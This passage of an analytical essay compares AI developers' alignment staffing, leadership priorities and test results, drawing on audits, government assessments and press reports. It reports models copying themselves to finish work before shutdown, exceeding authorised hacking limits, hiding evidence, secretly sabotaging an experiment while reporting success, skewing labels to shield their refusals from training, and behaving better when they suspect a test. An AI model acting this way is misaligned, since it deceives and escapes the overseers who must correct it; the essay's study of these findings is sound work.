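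Distillation can also damage alignment that a student already has. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026), students that learned only harmless tasks from a teacher became better at those tasks but also more willing to help with harmful requests. The experiments changed only a small set of added weights, so the size of the effect may differ when a developer retrains a whole model. Developers could easily overlook such damage, because evaluations of a student usually measure whether it kept the teacher's skills. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) points out that these evaluations do not check which of the teacher's safety traits the student acquired.

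### Small teams and Chinese developers

A lagging developer can also start from a model that someone else has aligned. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker et al., 2026) describes how the information company Thomson Reuters did this with Qwen3.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The technical team, including everyone who worked on capabilities, never exceeded three dozen people, and it developed the models in three months. The final training run for the larger model cost less than $450,000, but the whole programme, including earlier research and infrastructure, cost about $40 million.

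Part of the project was to realign Qwen with a written constitution. A joint laboratory with Imperial College London produced a realigned version called Snowdon. Further training of Snowdon produced the finished model, Thomson.

| Score (%) | Qwen3.5 | Snowdon | Thomson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political neutrality | 51.5 | 85.3 | 97.3 |
| Robustness | 66.7 | 42.2 | 60.3 |
| Adversarial testing | 95.9 | 78.8 | 93.4 |

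Snowdon was much more politically neutral than Qwen, as its makers intended, but did worse on both of the other measures. Thomson recovered most of the loss. Its later training included a stage meant to restore abilities that realignment had weakened. Chen and colleagues used a free safety dataset from Nvidia, among others, for that stage. In a smaller pair of models, realignment lowered robustness by only 1.4 points, so a large loss is not inevitable. The team could see the problem because it tested for more than neutrality, and a follower that measured only neutrality would have thought Snowdon a complete success.

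The Chinese developer DeepSeek has adopted several techniques from this family. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) explains that the company trains its model to judge answers as well as write them, so it needs only a small, varied set of human ratings. DeepSeek also trains more than ten specialist models and distils them into one. Reflection used the same approach to combine a model trained for difficult tasks with one trained for alignment. Because both companies distil from their own models, they can use the teacher model's full output probabilities and don't need text from a rival's model.

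Developers can use these techniques for whatever aims they choose. *Benchmarking LLM Compliance with China AI Generated Content Regulations* (2026) found that Chinese models follow China's content rules more closely than foreign models do, especially on ideological points such as "socialist core values". The gap was narrower on commercial matters. Chinese developers can evidently shape their models' behaviour when they have a strong reason to. If the same models do badly on other aspects of alignment, a lack of basic methods is therefore a less likely explanation, though it is probably easier to train a model to avoid forbidden topics than to be honest in a long and complicated task.

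### What the leading developers keep private

The leading developers publish papers and statements of intended behaviour, but usually keep their training data, reward models and many internal test results private. The data matter a great deal, as Anthropic's experiment with the rewriting step showed, and anyone working from the paper alone would have to recreate the example conversations. Houssard (2025), in *Towards Industrial Convergence*, notes that access to large private databases is one of industry's advantages over universities in AI generally. Public code does not always solve the problem, since studies Houssard cites found that much of the code academics share is badly maintained and often does not work.

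A reward model is trained on thousands of human or AI judgements about which answers are better. Without one, a follower must collect its own judgements, and may repeat errors that the leader has already corrected. With access to the leader's internal tests, it could also see which methods failed. Reflection's account of its abandoned five-level grading is useful for this reason, and companies rarely publish such detail. Developers have a respectable reason to keep some tests private, because a model trained on a test can pass it without behaving well elsewhere.

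Outsiders often cannot tell how much of a closed product's good behaviour comes from the model and how much comes from filters around it. Chen and colleagues left the closed models out of their adversarial testing because those products probably had unknown filters, which would have made the comparison unfair. A follower that distils from such a product may copy the combined behaviour of the model and its filters and wrongly credit all of it to alignment training.

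### Familiar faults and unfamiliar ones

A published method is usually designed to fix a fault that someone has already found, and it may not work on the next one. For instance, researchers have found that when a model learns to reward hack, which means scoring well without really doing the task, it can start to misbehave more widely. One proposed protection is to train the model on invented documents that change its beliefs, but *Shallow Beliefs* reports that this does not prevent the wider misbehaviour.

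*A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) warns that Constitutional AI can teach a model to repeat the language of safety without understanding it. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) argues that training on refusals is especially unsuited to agents, AI systems that act for a user, because whether an action is safe depends on what the user intended and permitted. If the training examples leave this out, the model can learn only what dangerous requests tend to look like.

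Beam illustrates the difference between conversation and action. It refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests in Reflection's conversational tests. The company also ran Petri on 16 scenarios in which the model had a job and a chance to weaken some control over itself. Beam never resisted shutdown or disabled oversight. But in one scenario it learned that it would be shut down before it could finish its work and began copying itself to an outside workspace so that the copy could finish. It usually acknowledged in its reasoning that this was not allowed, and it never told anyone.

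The scenario was one of three on unauthorised persistence, each with 20 runs, and Beam's overall rate across them was about 0.3. If Reflection discarded few runs, Beam must have done this nearly every time. Reflection says that Beam's stated aim was to complete the task and that self-preservation was not its motive. Some other models scored zero only because they did not notice that the shutdown would interrupt them.

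Gray Swan, which specialises in attacks on AI models, got a similar result in its tests. Beam stayed within its authorised limits in all five runs of a hacking exercise that it could solve without exceeding them, but went outside them in four of five runs when it could not succeed otherwise. Although five runs are very few, the limits were explicit, so missing information about what the user permitted cannot be the whole explanation.

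A company with more alignment experts might still have had these faults. Anthropic's models have also gone outside their sandboxes, and OpenAI shelved a model partly because it exceeded its instructions. Reflection's case also partly supports the view that methods spread without the people who devised them, because a newcomer used a free tool to find a serious fault in its own model. But a free tool cannot provide the remedy, and the developer still has to decide whether to delay a release until there is one.

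Much of the practical harm from AI comes from familiar faults, which is the best reply to the worry about unfamiliar ones. Flattery, invented facts and help with crimes affect people now, and researchers have described all three at length. OpenAI released its flattering version of GPT‑4o in 2025 without a test for sycophancy in its launch process. Petri now scores sycophancy by default, and Anthropic says that a researcher can use it to test an idea about a model's behaviour with only minutes of hands-on work. Known methods can also produce large improvements. Before reinforcement learning, Beam gave wrong answers when it reasoned for longer to 41% of the test questions that it declined to answer when it reasoned briefly. Afterwards the figure was 12%.

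The reply has a limit, because sometimes nobody knows how to remove a familiar fault. Gray Swan's automated attacker made up to 200 attempts in each scenario to get harmful help from Beam or to trick it with hidden instructions. Single attempts rarely worked, and the attacker succeeded in fewer than half of the scenarios about biological and chemical weapons. In the other areas, it eventually succeeded in most scenarios. Even if each attempt had only a 1% chance, 200 independent attempts would succeed at least once about 87% of the time (1 − 0.99^200). The leading developers have not eliminated this fault either, so a follower cannot copy a complete solution from them.

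A lagging developer has little excuse for faults that known methods reduce. The methods are public, the basic tests are free, and the developer can pay specialists for harder ones, as Reflection did. If it still releases a model without checking for flattery or deception, lack of access to the methods is unlikely to be the reason.

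## The view that leadership priorities and computing power matter more than staff

A developer that skips a free test for flattery or deception may have staff who could run it but leaders who do not want the delay. Any company that can train a frontier model already pays for enormous numbers of chips and very good engineers. If it employs only a handful of people on alignment, its leaders have probably chosen to spend the money on something else. Hiring more researchers would then change little, because the leaders would not have to equip them or act on their findings.

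Most of the evidence for this view comes from two companies. xAI had very few safety staff. OpenAI had a strong team working on the alignment of future systems, but reportedly refused the team much of the computing power it asked for.

### Who was responsible for safety at xAI

Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, saying it would be a safer alternative to OpenAI, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). He merged xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, with his rocket company, SpaceX, in February 2026. In October he said the business, by then called SpaceXAI, would be renamed SpaceXSI, according to Chu's *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive* (2026).

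In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4 without publishing a safety report, although most leading developers had published some safety information about their most powerful models (Fortune, 2025). xAI may still have tested the model, and Dan Hendrycks, a director of the non-profit Center for AI Safety who advises xAI, disputed a criticism of its testing. The same summer, Grok began praising Hitler on Musk's social network, X, and xAI had to change the chatbot.

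Nolan's *X-odus* (2026) reports that Jimmy Ba, a co-founder of xAI, led both research and safety. A few other senior people oversaw product safety, AI safety and the model's behaviour, and three of them announced in early December 2025 that they were leaving. Intelligibberish's *When AI Safety Teams Quit* names them as Vincent Stark, Norman Mu and Alex Chen, and notes that none gave a reason. Ba left in February 2026, in the same week as another co-founder, Tony Wu. At least 11 engineers announced their departures that week, according to Ha's *Is safety is ‘dead’ at xAI?* (2026). By the end of March, all of Musk's co-founders had left, according to MindStudio.

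The many departures are weak evidence about safety, although they look bad. Ba thanked Musk in his farewell message, and Nolan found the reasons for the exits unclear. Several people who left were starting their own companies, some with money from the SpaceX merger.

### What former employees say

The size of xAI's safety team is less certain because the figures come from two unnamed people. *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, reports their account that the team had two or three members for most of 2025, while similar teams at rivals had dozens. The team's job was to prevent major harms, such as a user building a cyberweapon. Mu's job was to lead post-training and reasoning safety, so other people at xAI may have done alignment work outside this team.

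Former employees also told Siddiqui and colleagues that xAI's priorities changed in 2025. Musk pressed staff to raise "user active seconds", a measure of how long people spend talking to Grok. xAI had told the people who label its training data to skip sexual material so that Grok would not learn to produce it, but by the summer it had changed this rule. Safety staff at X repeatedly warned managers that the company's AI tools could produce illegal sexual images. In December xAI built its image editor into X. The Centre for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, estimated that Grok then made about 3 million sexualised images over 11 days, including roughly 23,000 that appeared to show children.

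If these accounts are right, they are the best evidence in the xAI case for the leadership view. The company had hundreds of "AI tutors" rating Grok's answers. Managers could have used them to teach Grok to refuse sexual requests, but instead had some of them train it on sexual conversations. A few more alignment researchers would not have changed that decision.

The images were less clearly a failure of alignment, since a chatbot that makes pictures its developer allows is staying within its limits. Musk said that Grok refuses to produce anything illegal, that he knew of no naked images of minors, and that the company immediately fixes any bug users expose by hacking. If illegal images got past xAI's own rules, its safeguards failed too. Grok's praise of Hitler is a better example of a model misbehaving, since xAI changed the model afterwards.

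Two other former employees spoke anonymously to The Verge for *What's behind the mass exodus at xAI?* (Field, 2026). One called safety "a dead org at xAI" and said the company had let the safety team go, leaving little review of its models beyond basic filters. The other said engineers put their work straight into the product, for a long time without human review, and that Musk was trying to make Grok "more unhinged" because he saw safety as a form of censorship. Field could check one of these claims, as the new organisation chart that Musk had shared showed no safety team.

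Musk explained the departures and the chart differently. He said that xAI had parted with some people to "improve speed of execution", according to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*. Fortune (2026) cites a report that he also told staff at a meeting that some people are better suited to the early stages of a company. He said of the missing safety team that "everyone's job is safety" and dismissed separate safety departments as a way to reassure outsiders (MEXC, *Everyone’s job is safety*, 2026).

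A company can spread safety work across its teams in good faith, but someone still needs the authority to stop a launch, and Musk did not make clear in his reply who had it. xAI had also been advertising new safety jobs since the scandal over the images, which suggests it still had a use for safety specialists. At least one of these jobs involved detecting abuse, spam and harm to children, which is closer to moderation than to alignment.

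### Devin Kim's lawsuit

Devin Kim joined xAI in 2024 as an early member of its post-training team, later led work on research tools, and left in September 2025. On 9 June 2026 he sued xAI and SpaceX in a California court, alleging that xAI had fired him for raising safety concerns. No court had tested his claims when eWeek's *xAI Fired Engineer Who Raised Grok Safety Concerns, Lawsuit Claims* (2026) and other reports described them that week. Neither company immediately responded to reporters.

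Bellan (2026), in *xAI fired an engineer who raised alarms about Grok safety*, gives the fullest account of the complaint. Kim alleges that he warned repeatedly that Grok could stir up discrimination and spread information about weapons of mass destruction. He blames his supervisor, Ba, and says Ba once told him that "AI will kill us all anyway". He also alleges that in August 2025 Ba misdescribed the model Grok Code 1 to avoid tests that European law required. According to Kim, Ba would rather release an unsafe model than one that performed poorly, and Musk had to step in. Kim planned to present his safety findings to the company's leaders in the week of 15 September. According to the complaint, Ba dismissed him before he could do so, without a satisfactory reason. Bellan asked Ba for comment but reported no reply.

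Kim has money at stake, and he had become president of the Center for AI Safety a week before he sued. His lawyers say Musk wanted proper safety tests and Ba ignored him, but The Verge's second source blamed Musk. Both accounts could be partly right, since Musk may have wanted the tests that the law required and also a chatbot with fewer restrictions. A leader was the obstacle in either account, but the remedy differs. If Ba was the problem, safety work at xAI should have become easier after he left.

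### OpenAI's promise of 20%

When OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in July 2023, it promised in *Introducing Superalignment* to devote "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to aligning systems more intelligent than people. The new team would not necessarily get all of this computing power, because OpenAI promised it to the problem and expected many teams to contribute. OpenAI also did not say how it would spread the 20% over the four years.

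In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), a person familiar with the team's work said nobody had explained whether the promise meant 20% every year, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year at first with most of it in the fourth year. OpenAI dissolved the team after about ten months. The table shows how much computing power OpenAI would have owed the team by then, assuming an even supply within each year.

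| Reading of the promise | Due after ten months, as a share of computing power secured by July 2023 |
|---|---|
| 20% every year | about 17% |
| 5% a year | about 4% |
| 1–2% a year for three years, the rest in the fourth | about 1–2% |

The team seems to have received very little. In *OpenAI #16*, the blogger thezvi quotes a 2026 New Yorker profile of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, in which four people who worked on or closely with the team put its real share at 1–2% of the company's computing power. One researcher added that most of this was on the oldest machines with the worst chips. That percentage is of all the company's computing power, which was probably growing, so the team's share of what OpenAI had secured by July 2023 would be somewhat larger. Even so, the estimate fits the third reading much better than the first.

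OpenAI probably had no plan to supply most of the 20% later, in the fourth year. When Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, complained to Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, she reportedly told him to stop pressing because the commitment had never been realistic.

Kahn spoke to about six people familiar with the team, all of whom said it had received nothing close to 20%. OpenAI set computing budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for extra "flex" capacity in between, but managers routinely refused the team's requests. Most of the sources said the problem got worse after November 2023, when Ilya Sutskever, the team's other leader, voted with the board to dismiss Altman, who soon returned. Sutskever then stopped directing the team, and no one else on it had enough standing to argue for its budget. One source said instead that the shortage had existed from the start.

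OpenAI did not respond to Kahn, but it has since disputed the researchers' belief that it kept its better hardware for work that made money. After Leike resigned, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thanked him and called for rigorous testing and a tight feedback loop. The company moved the remaining staff, about 25 people, into other research teams. In *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, Holmes thought the move made some sense but agreed that critics had good reason to be sceptical.

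The Superalignment case is a better test of the leadership view than xAI because the team already had skilled people. In December 2023 it published a paper on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but a source said a lack of computing power held back its more ambitious ideas. The team was studying future systems, so its treatment is strong evidence of OpenAI's priorities but weak evidence of how well the company had aligned the version of ChatGPT then in use.

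No frontier developer seems to publish how much computing power its alignment staff get today. Tech Brew reports that Altman told The New Yorker only that OpenAI would still "run safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects". A published percentage would help, but the company would need to define what it counts as alignment. Post-training makes a model more useful as well as better behaved, so a company that counted all of it as alignment could report a large share without giving its alignment researchers any more computing power.

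### Ten people in a careless company

In *Ten people on the inside*, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research considered what a small group could do with little backing (Shlegeris, 2025). He imagines a company in a hurry, where ten employees take misalignment seriously but the leaders do not, though they occasionally talk about AI risk. The ten have some freedom because the company lets people start projects without much permission, but they have little political capital. They keep their jobs by making it easier for the company to tolerate them than to fire them.

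Their safety measures therefore have to require few resources and not make anyone else's work harder, or other teams will undo them. The ten can use complicated methods if they can keep the complication inside their own team. Shlegeris thinks that "ten is much better than zero" and that a thoughtful group could still reduce the danger substantially.

Readers disagreed first about the budget. Shlegeris sometimes imagines the ten having 3% of the company's computing power. At a company with 1,000 researchers, that would give each of the ten about three times the average share. A commenter who had argued for the higher figure said that it would be easy to justify much of what the ten wanted on other grounds, such as monitoring how staff use the company's AI or training a model to give better forecasts.

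Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind also started from 1% but suggested a lower figure of about 0.3%. He argued that safety work needs less computing power than capabilities work, and that if leaders thought the ten people's projects were more useful than everyone else's, they would already have assigned other people to them.

As a rough check, the Superalignment team had about 25 people and 1–2% of OpenAI's computing power, the equivalent of 0.4–0.8% for ten people. That team had a public promise behind it and, at first, the chief scientist to argue for it. The imagined ten have neither, so 3% looks too high and Shah's 0.3% looks closer. A small share can still be a lot of money. At a hypothetical company that spent $10 billion a year on computing, 0.3% would be $30 million, or $3 million for each of the ten, compared with $96,000 a year for a MATS fellow whose allowance is $8,000 a month. Shah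 thought 0.3% was enough for useful work.

His main objection was that there are "approximately zero useful things" that make nobody's work harder, because large companies run complicated systems under many constraints. Even asking a colleague for information takes up their time. Another commenter agreed, describing products that barely work and engineers who have moved on to other projects. Anyone who wants to change such a product has to offer a benefit that outweighs the risk of breaking it.

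Shlegeris's side replied that Shah was generalising from Google, whose systems are unusually complicated, and that the ten would mostly work on AI that the company uses internally. Shah allowed one exception, that the ten could monitor internal use by reading records of what AI agents had done instead of approving each action beforehand. This would slow some people down, but probably not by much, and the records might also help the company find ordinary faults.

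The reports about xAI support Shah's point about how hard it is to get information. Safety staff at X had trouble finding out which xAI team to contact with their concerns. They also wanted to restrict a feature that was attracting users, a much bigger demand on the company than reading records. Shlegeris's argument works best for measures the company barely notices, so it applies less well to the image scandal, where the useful measure would have been obvious to everyone.

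The ten people's abilities matter too. Shah doubted that ten randomly chosen safety researchers would achieve much, though a well-selected group might do more. Shlegeris's side accepted that at least some of the ten would need unusual drive and political skill. If so, a careless company needs particular people as well as computing power, and those who hold the leadership view cannot dismiss staff altogether.

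### Whether low priority drives researchers away

Leaders' priorities can cause a shortage of alignment staff. OpenAI's promise of computing power is good evidence of this because Leike later called it "a pretty effective retention tool". If the promise kept researchers at OpenAI, failing to deliver the chips would make it easier for them to leave, as many did.

Altman has given a similar explanation, saying that his "vibes" did not fit a lot of traditional AI safety work. The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation* presents this as his account of why so many safety researchers had left. Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that people focused on safety were becoming "increasingly marginalized".

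People leave for different reasons. Shlegeris, who had talked to many who left, said most had found their company very unpleasant to work at and thought their research would go better elsewhere. A former OpenAI employee replied that distrust of the company's leaders had been a significant reason to leave, but its particular safety policies had not. A company that adopted better policies under the same leaders might therefore still struggle to keep people who distrust them.

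It is plausible but unproven that leadership priorities at xAI have deterred safety researchers. The company recruited senior safety staff, so researchers did not avoid it completely, but three of those staff left in a single month without saying why. Records of its hiring drive in early 2026 could show whether good candidates turned it down.

Losing staff can also lower the priority of alignment, as happened when Sutskever stopped speaking for the Superalignment team. New leaders who cared about the work would have to rebuild a team without the people who best knew what it needed.

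### Whether staff can change priorities from within

Employees do sometimes change their leaders' minds. The New Yorker profile describes an earlier plan at OpenAI to get competing countries to fund the company by making it seem dangerous for any of them not to. Executives dropped the plan after several employees talked about quitting. Brockman says the idea was never serious, but a critic of the plan believed the risk of losing staff mattered more to Altman than the risk of conflict between great powers.

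OpenAI's employees used their power over their leaders most dramatically in November 2023, when the board dismissed Altman and a staff rebellion brought him back. Their power was enormous, but most of them used it for something other than alignment. Sutskever lost his influence, and the Superalignment team did not benefit.

Staff may also win an argument with leadership and still not get what they asked for. Before he left to found Anthropic, Dario Amodei gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands for a deal with Microsoft. The top item was a promise in OpenAI's charter that the company might one day stop competing with another developer and help that developer instead. Altman agreed, according to the same profile, but Amodei later found that the deal let Microsoft block any merger. He confronted Altman, who at first denied that the provision existed. Altman says he does not remember this.

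Kim's allegations, if true, show that an insider can have influence but is also vulnerable. Musk intervened over the European tests, so pressure from the top could stop a careless decision, but Kim lost his job before he could present his findings. One commenter on Shlegeris's essay feared more generally that a company would decide that people who worry about misalignment cause trouble and stop hiring them.

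A threat to quit works only if leaders would mind the loss. At a company that places little value on alignment work, ten alignment researchers have less leverage than ten of its best engineers, who could demand safety tests and expect leaders to listen. Leike seems to have had the wider workforce in mind when he resigned. In the parting message that Goldman (2024) quotes, he told all OpenAI employees that he believed they could "ship" the cultural change the company needed.

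## Whether developers with more alignment staff have better-aligned models

If lagging developers lack skilled people, models from well-staffed companies should behave better, especially in situations no published method covers. If methods spread without the people who devised them, the difference should be small, and smallest for faults researchers described long ago. If leaders and computing power matter more than staff, a company's models should get better or worse as its priorities change, even if its staff stays the same.

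A simple comparison of developers can't separate all three explanations, because leaders who care about alignment also hire people to work on it. If a well-staffed company had well-behaved models, either its skilled staff or its leadership could explain the result equally well. The result would count mainly against the view that alignment methods are easy to copy.

### The same tests on several developers' models

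*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed recent comparison. The researchers used Petri, the free auditing program, to put models from six developers into invented workplaces, usually with 20 runs per model per scenario. Another model, GPT‑5.5, sorted the transcripts by outcome.

In one scenario, a founder who is closing his start-up has paid himself $35,000 and wants an AI agent on his laptop to help him hide the payment. DeepSeek V4 created or changed a company record in a way that could conceal evidence in all 20 runs, xAI's Grok 4.3 in 19, OpenAI's GPT‑5.5 in 13, and Claude Opus 4.8 in one. In one transcript, GPT‑5.5 removed the payment from a spreadsheet but refused to rewrite the board's minutes to make the payment look approved.

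Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did worst in a scenario about sabotage, in which an agent at an AI company has objected to a training experiment and lost the argument. Gemini secretly interfered in 11 of 20 runs. In one transcript it replaced the data the experiment depended on with zeros, then reported that the run had completed successfully. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, secretly interfered once. The other ten models never did, though all of them sometimes openly blocked or changed the experiment without permission.

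Claude models did worst in an experiment that asked models to judge whether another model had obeyed its operator. The other model had always refused on ethical grounds, so the correct label was "non-compliant", but the judge was told that the developer would use this label to train such refusals away. Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 74% of 90 attempts, compared with 11% for GPT‑5.5 and 1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. When the researchers said that the developer would instead penalise responses labelled "compliant", the rate for Opus 4.8 fell to 3%, so the expected effect on training had evidently changed its answers.

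Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking models by these rates. They were searching for striking failures and adjusted the scenarios against particular models, so a model with a low rate may not have been tested on the version that would make it fail. The labelling experiment also puts Claude at a disadvantage, because every refusal came from a Claude model and concerned a cause that Claude models tend to defend.

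Broader sets of tests are less open to this problem. In January 2026 Anthropic ran 181 Petri scenarios on each model with two auditors and had judge models from three developers score every transcript, which gave 1,086 scores per model. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT‑5.2 did best overall, with about equal results. Grok 4 deceived users unusually often, typically by doing something nobody had asked for and then misdescribing it when questioned.

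*Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) tested 24 models on 904 scenarios. Models that did well on one behaviour tended to do well on others, which suggests that a general ranking has some meaning. Self-preservation was an exception, since models that did well on the other behaviours tended to do worse on it. Most models scored near the top on harmful content and sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). Tests that most models pass are of little use for comparing developers, but these results would be expected if methods for fixing familiar faults had spread.

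### Government tests of Chinese models

Governments have mostly tested security and misuse, which are only part of alignment. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's testing centre CAISI, examines an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. None of 31 publicly known attacks hijacked the model through instructions hidden in emails, calendars or documents. When CAISI used an automated system to invent new attacks for each model it tested, GLM-5.2 seemed to hold out longer than other open-weight models, but not as long as the closed American ones.

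CAISI found a similar split in GLM‑5.2's refusals. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, but never refused in ten longer tasks that involved building an attack without a stated malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models, though less often than other Chinese models.

These results fit both the view that methods spread and the main limitation of that view. Z.ai had protected its model well against known attacks and obvious requests, but less well against new attacks and requests that look innocent. Some of the gap may come from filters, however, because the American models ran with their developers' filters on, while CAISI ran GLM‑5.2 on its own servers from the downloaded weights.

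Other Chinese models have done worse. CAISI found DeepSeek's models more vulnerable to hijacking than leading American ones. In July 2026, a joint British and American assessment found that the safeguards on Moonshot's Kimi K3 did not stop it from helping with offensive hacking (Callahan, 2026, *Kimi K3 Assisted Offensive Cyber Ops ‘Without Pushback’*). A developer's nationality is therefore a poor substitute for the missing staff figures.

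### The results beside staff numbers

The table lists Lynch and colleagues' results for one model from each developer, alongside McAleese's count of technical safety staff in 2025 and Mentat's looser count for early 2026, both given earlier.

| Developer and model | Staff, 2025 | Staff, 2026 | Hid evidence | Secret sabotage | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.8 | 40 | about 170, with Google DeepMind | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 74% |
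| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30 | about 170, with Anthropic | 6 of 20 | 11 of 20 | 1% |
| OpenAI, GPT‑5.5 | 15 | about 200 | 13 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 11% |
| xAI, Grok 4.3 | not listed | 2 or 3 | 19 of 20 | 0 of 20 | – |
| Moonshot AI, Kimi K2.6 | no count | no count | 17 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 14% |
| DeepSeek, V4 | no count | no count | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 12% |

The four developers with staff figures rank in the same order on hiding evidence as in McAleese's staff count, if xAI is counted as having zero staff. If staffing were irrelevant, the two rankings would match by chance one time in 24 (1 / (4 × 3 × 2 × 1)).

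The match depends, though, on which of the three tests, two staff counts and available models are used. By the 2026 figures, OpenAI has the most staff, but its model hid evidence more often than Anthropic's or Google's. Replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which never hid evidence, would put Google ahead of Anthropic. For wrong labels, Anthropic comes last. With so many possible combinations, anyone looking for a match would have a good chance of finding one.

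Twenty runs are also too few to distinguish models with similar results. GPT‑5.5's result of 13 in 20 is compatible with a true rate from about 43% to 82%. The extremes are clearer. The true rate in this scenario was probably above 76% for Grok 4.3 and below 24% for Opus 4.8. Grok 4 also did badly in Anthropic's broader comparison, so models from the developer with the fewest known safety staff behaved poorly in two separate exercises. But this is one company, and its former employees blame its leaders at least as much as its lack of staff.

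### Grades for company policy

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, found a clearer pattern when it asked a panel of experts to grade nine companies in six areas for its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). Anthropic scored 2.66 (C+) on a scale that runs to 4.3, OpenAI 2.28 (C) and Google DeepMind 2.01 (C), according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). xAI scored 0.65 and DeepSeek 0.47, both failing grades, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic tops 2026 AI Safety Index*. Mistral, a French company, came last.

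The index mostly grades what companies do and disclose, so it is weaker evidence that staffing matters than it may appear. eWeek points out that the scores do not certify how safely any model performs. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), ten indicators concerned information sharing and four more concerned governance. A company could raise its grade by publishing a document without changing its models.

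A large staff also improves the grade directly. OpenAI led the summer ranking for risk assessment because it ran a wider range of tests and worked with a variety of outside testers, both of which require staff. The index therefore partly measures staff size, so its grades should correlate with the headcounts.

The index is more useful as evidence about leaders. Between the two editions, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Three of those companies employ most of the counted safety staff at AI developers, but that did not prevent the changes.

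### What else differs between developers

Developers with many alignment staff also tend to have more money, more computing power and more capable models. Greater capability can improve or worsen the results. A more capable agent is more likely to notice that a payment looks suspicious, but it is also better at concealing what it does.

In the January comparison, newer models did better than their predecessors on most measures, so differences between one company's latest model and a rival's older one are partly due to release date. CAISI judged GLM‑5.2 about as capable as GPT‑5.2, which had come out six months earlier. Matching models by release date would therefore pair GLM‑5.2 with a different American model than matching by capability would, and might give a different answer.

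One developer's staff may improve another developer's model. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the US science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable model. If he is right, some of Kimi's good behaviour may come from the work of Anthropic's researchers, and the gap between the two companies' models would understate what those researchers contribute.

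Another problem is that Anthropic, one of the developers being compared, has ties to the tests. It created Petri, Lynch began the summer study as an Anthropic fellow, and two of his co-authors work at the company. Lynch and his co-authors still published an experiment in which Claude did worst. But even when nobody favours a developer, it can gain an advantage by using the same kind of test during development. AEI's *AI has been a race to the bottom towards alignment* quotes Anthropic's Jan Leike calling the scores from such audits an "alignment metric to hill-climb on". Optimising for the score improves it, and may improve behaviour outside the test by a smaller amount.

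AI judges may add another bias. Lynch and colleagues designed their labelling experiment after noticing that a Claude judge had mislabelled some audits of Claude models. Using judges from three developers, as Anthropic did in January, reduces the influence of any one developer's judge.

### Models that suspect a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. OpenAI says its newer models can often tell when someone is testing them (AIAIAI.FYI, *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers*, 2026). In UK AISI's testing, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases, the highest published figure (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

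A simple model shows how this could upset a ranking. Suppose that an AI misbehaves at a rate *m* when it suspects nothing, always behaves well when it suspects a test, and suspects one in a share *q* of runs. The measured rate is then

measured rate = (1 − q) × m

Suppose a model has a true misconduct rate of 25% but suspects a test in 96% of runs and behaves well whenever it does. The test would then show misconduct in 1% of runs. A rival model with a true rate of 5% that suspects a test in 10% of runs would score 4.5% and look more than four times worse.

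Those numbers are for a bad case, since a model can consider that it might be in a test without believing it or changing its behaviour. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 7 of the 12 runs in which it mentioned that it might be in a test, and in 4 of the 8 in which it did not. There were too few runs for the difference to mean much, but suspecting a test clearly did not prevent the sabotage.

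Researchers can make tests harder to recognise. For the January comparison, Anthropic rewrote its scenarios to include more concrete background and added a classifier that sent back any implausible move by the auditor before the tested model saw it. These changes cut the rate at which Claude models voiced suspicion of being tested by a median of 47%. However, the temptations now came later and among ordinary material, so some models missed them, and a model that misses a temptation gets a good score without having resisted it.

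Some clues that a scenario is a test have to stay, because the test often depends on an unusual temptation. The bias may also favour a well-staffed developer. In the January tests, recent Claude models said they suspected a test far more often than Gemini 3 Pro did. The problem is also getting worse. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that let people monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than the UK institute had expected.

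### Good and bad models from the same company

Comparing models from the same company removes some of these difficulties, since the staff, budget and leaders are much the same. Such models can still differ greatly: three from Google hid evidence for the founder in 0, 6 and 13 of 20 runs. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's public models and found none that seemed seriously misaligned (Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025)). OpenAI's o3 was the most robust, while its GPT‑4o, GPT‑4.1 and o4‑mini were more willing to help with misuse, including by giving detailed instructions for making drugs.

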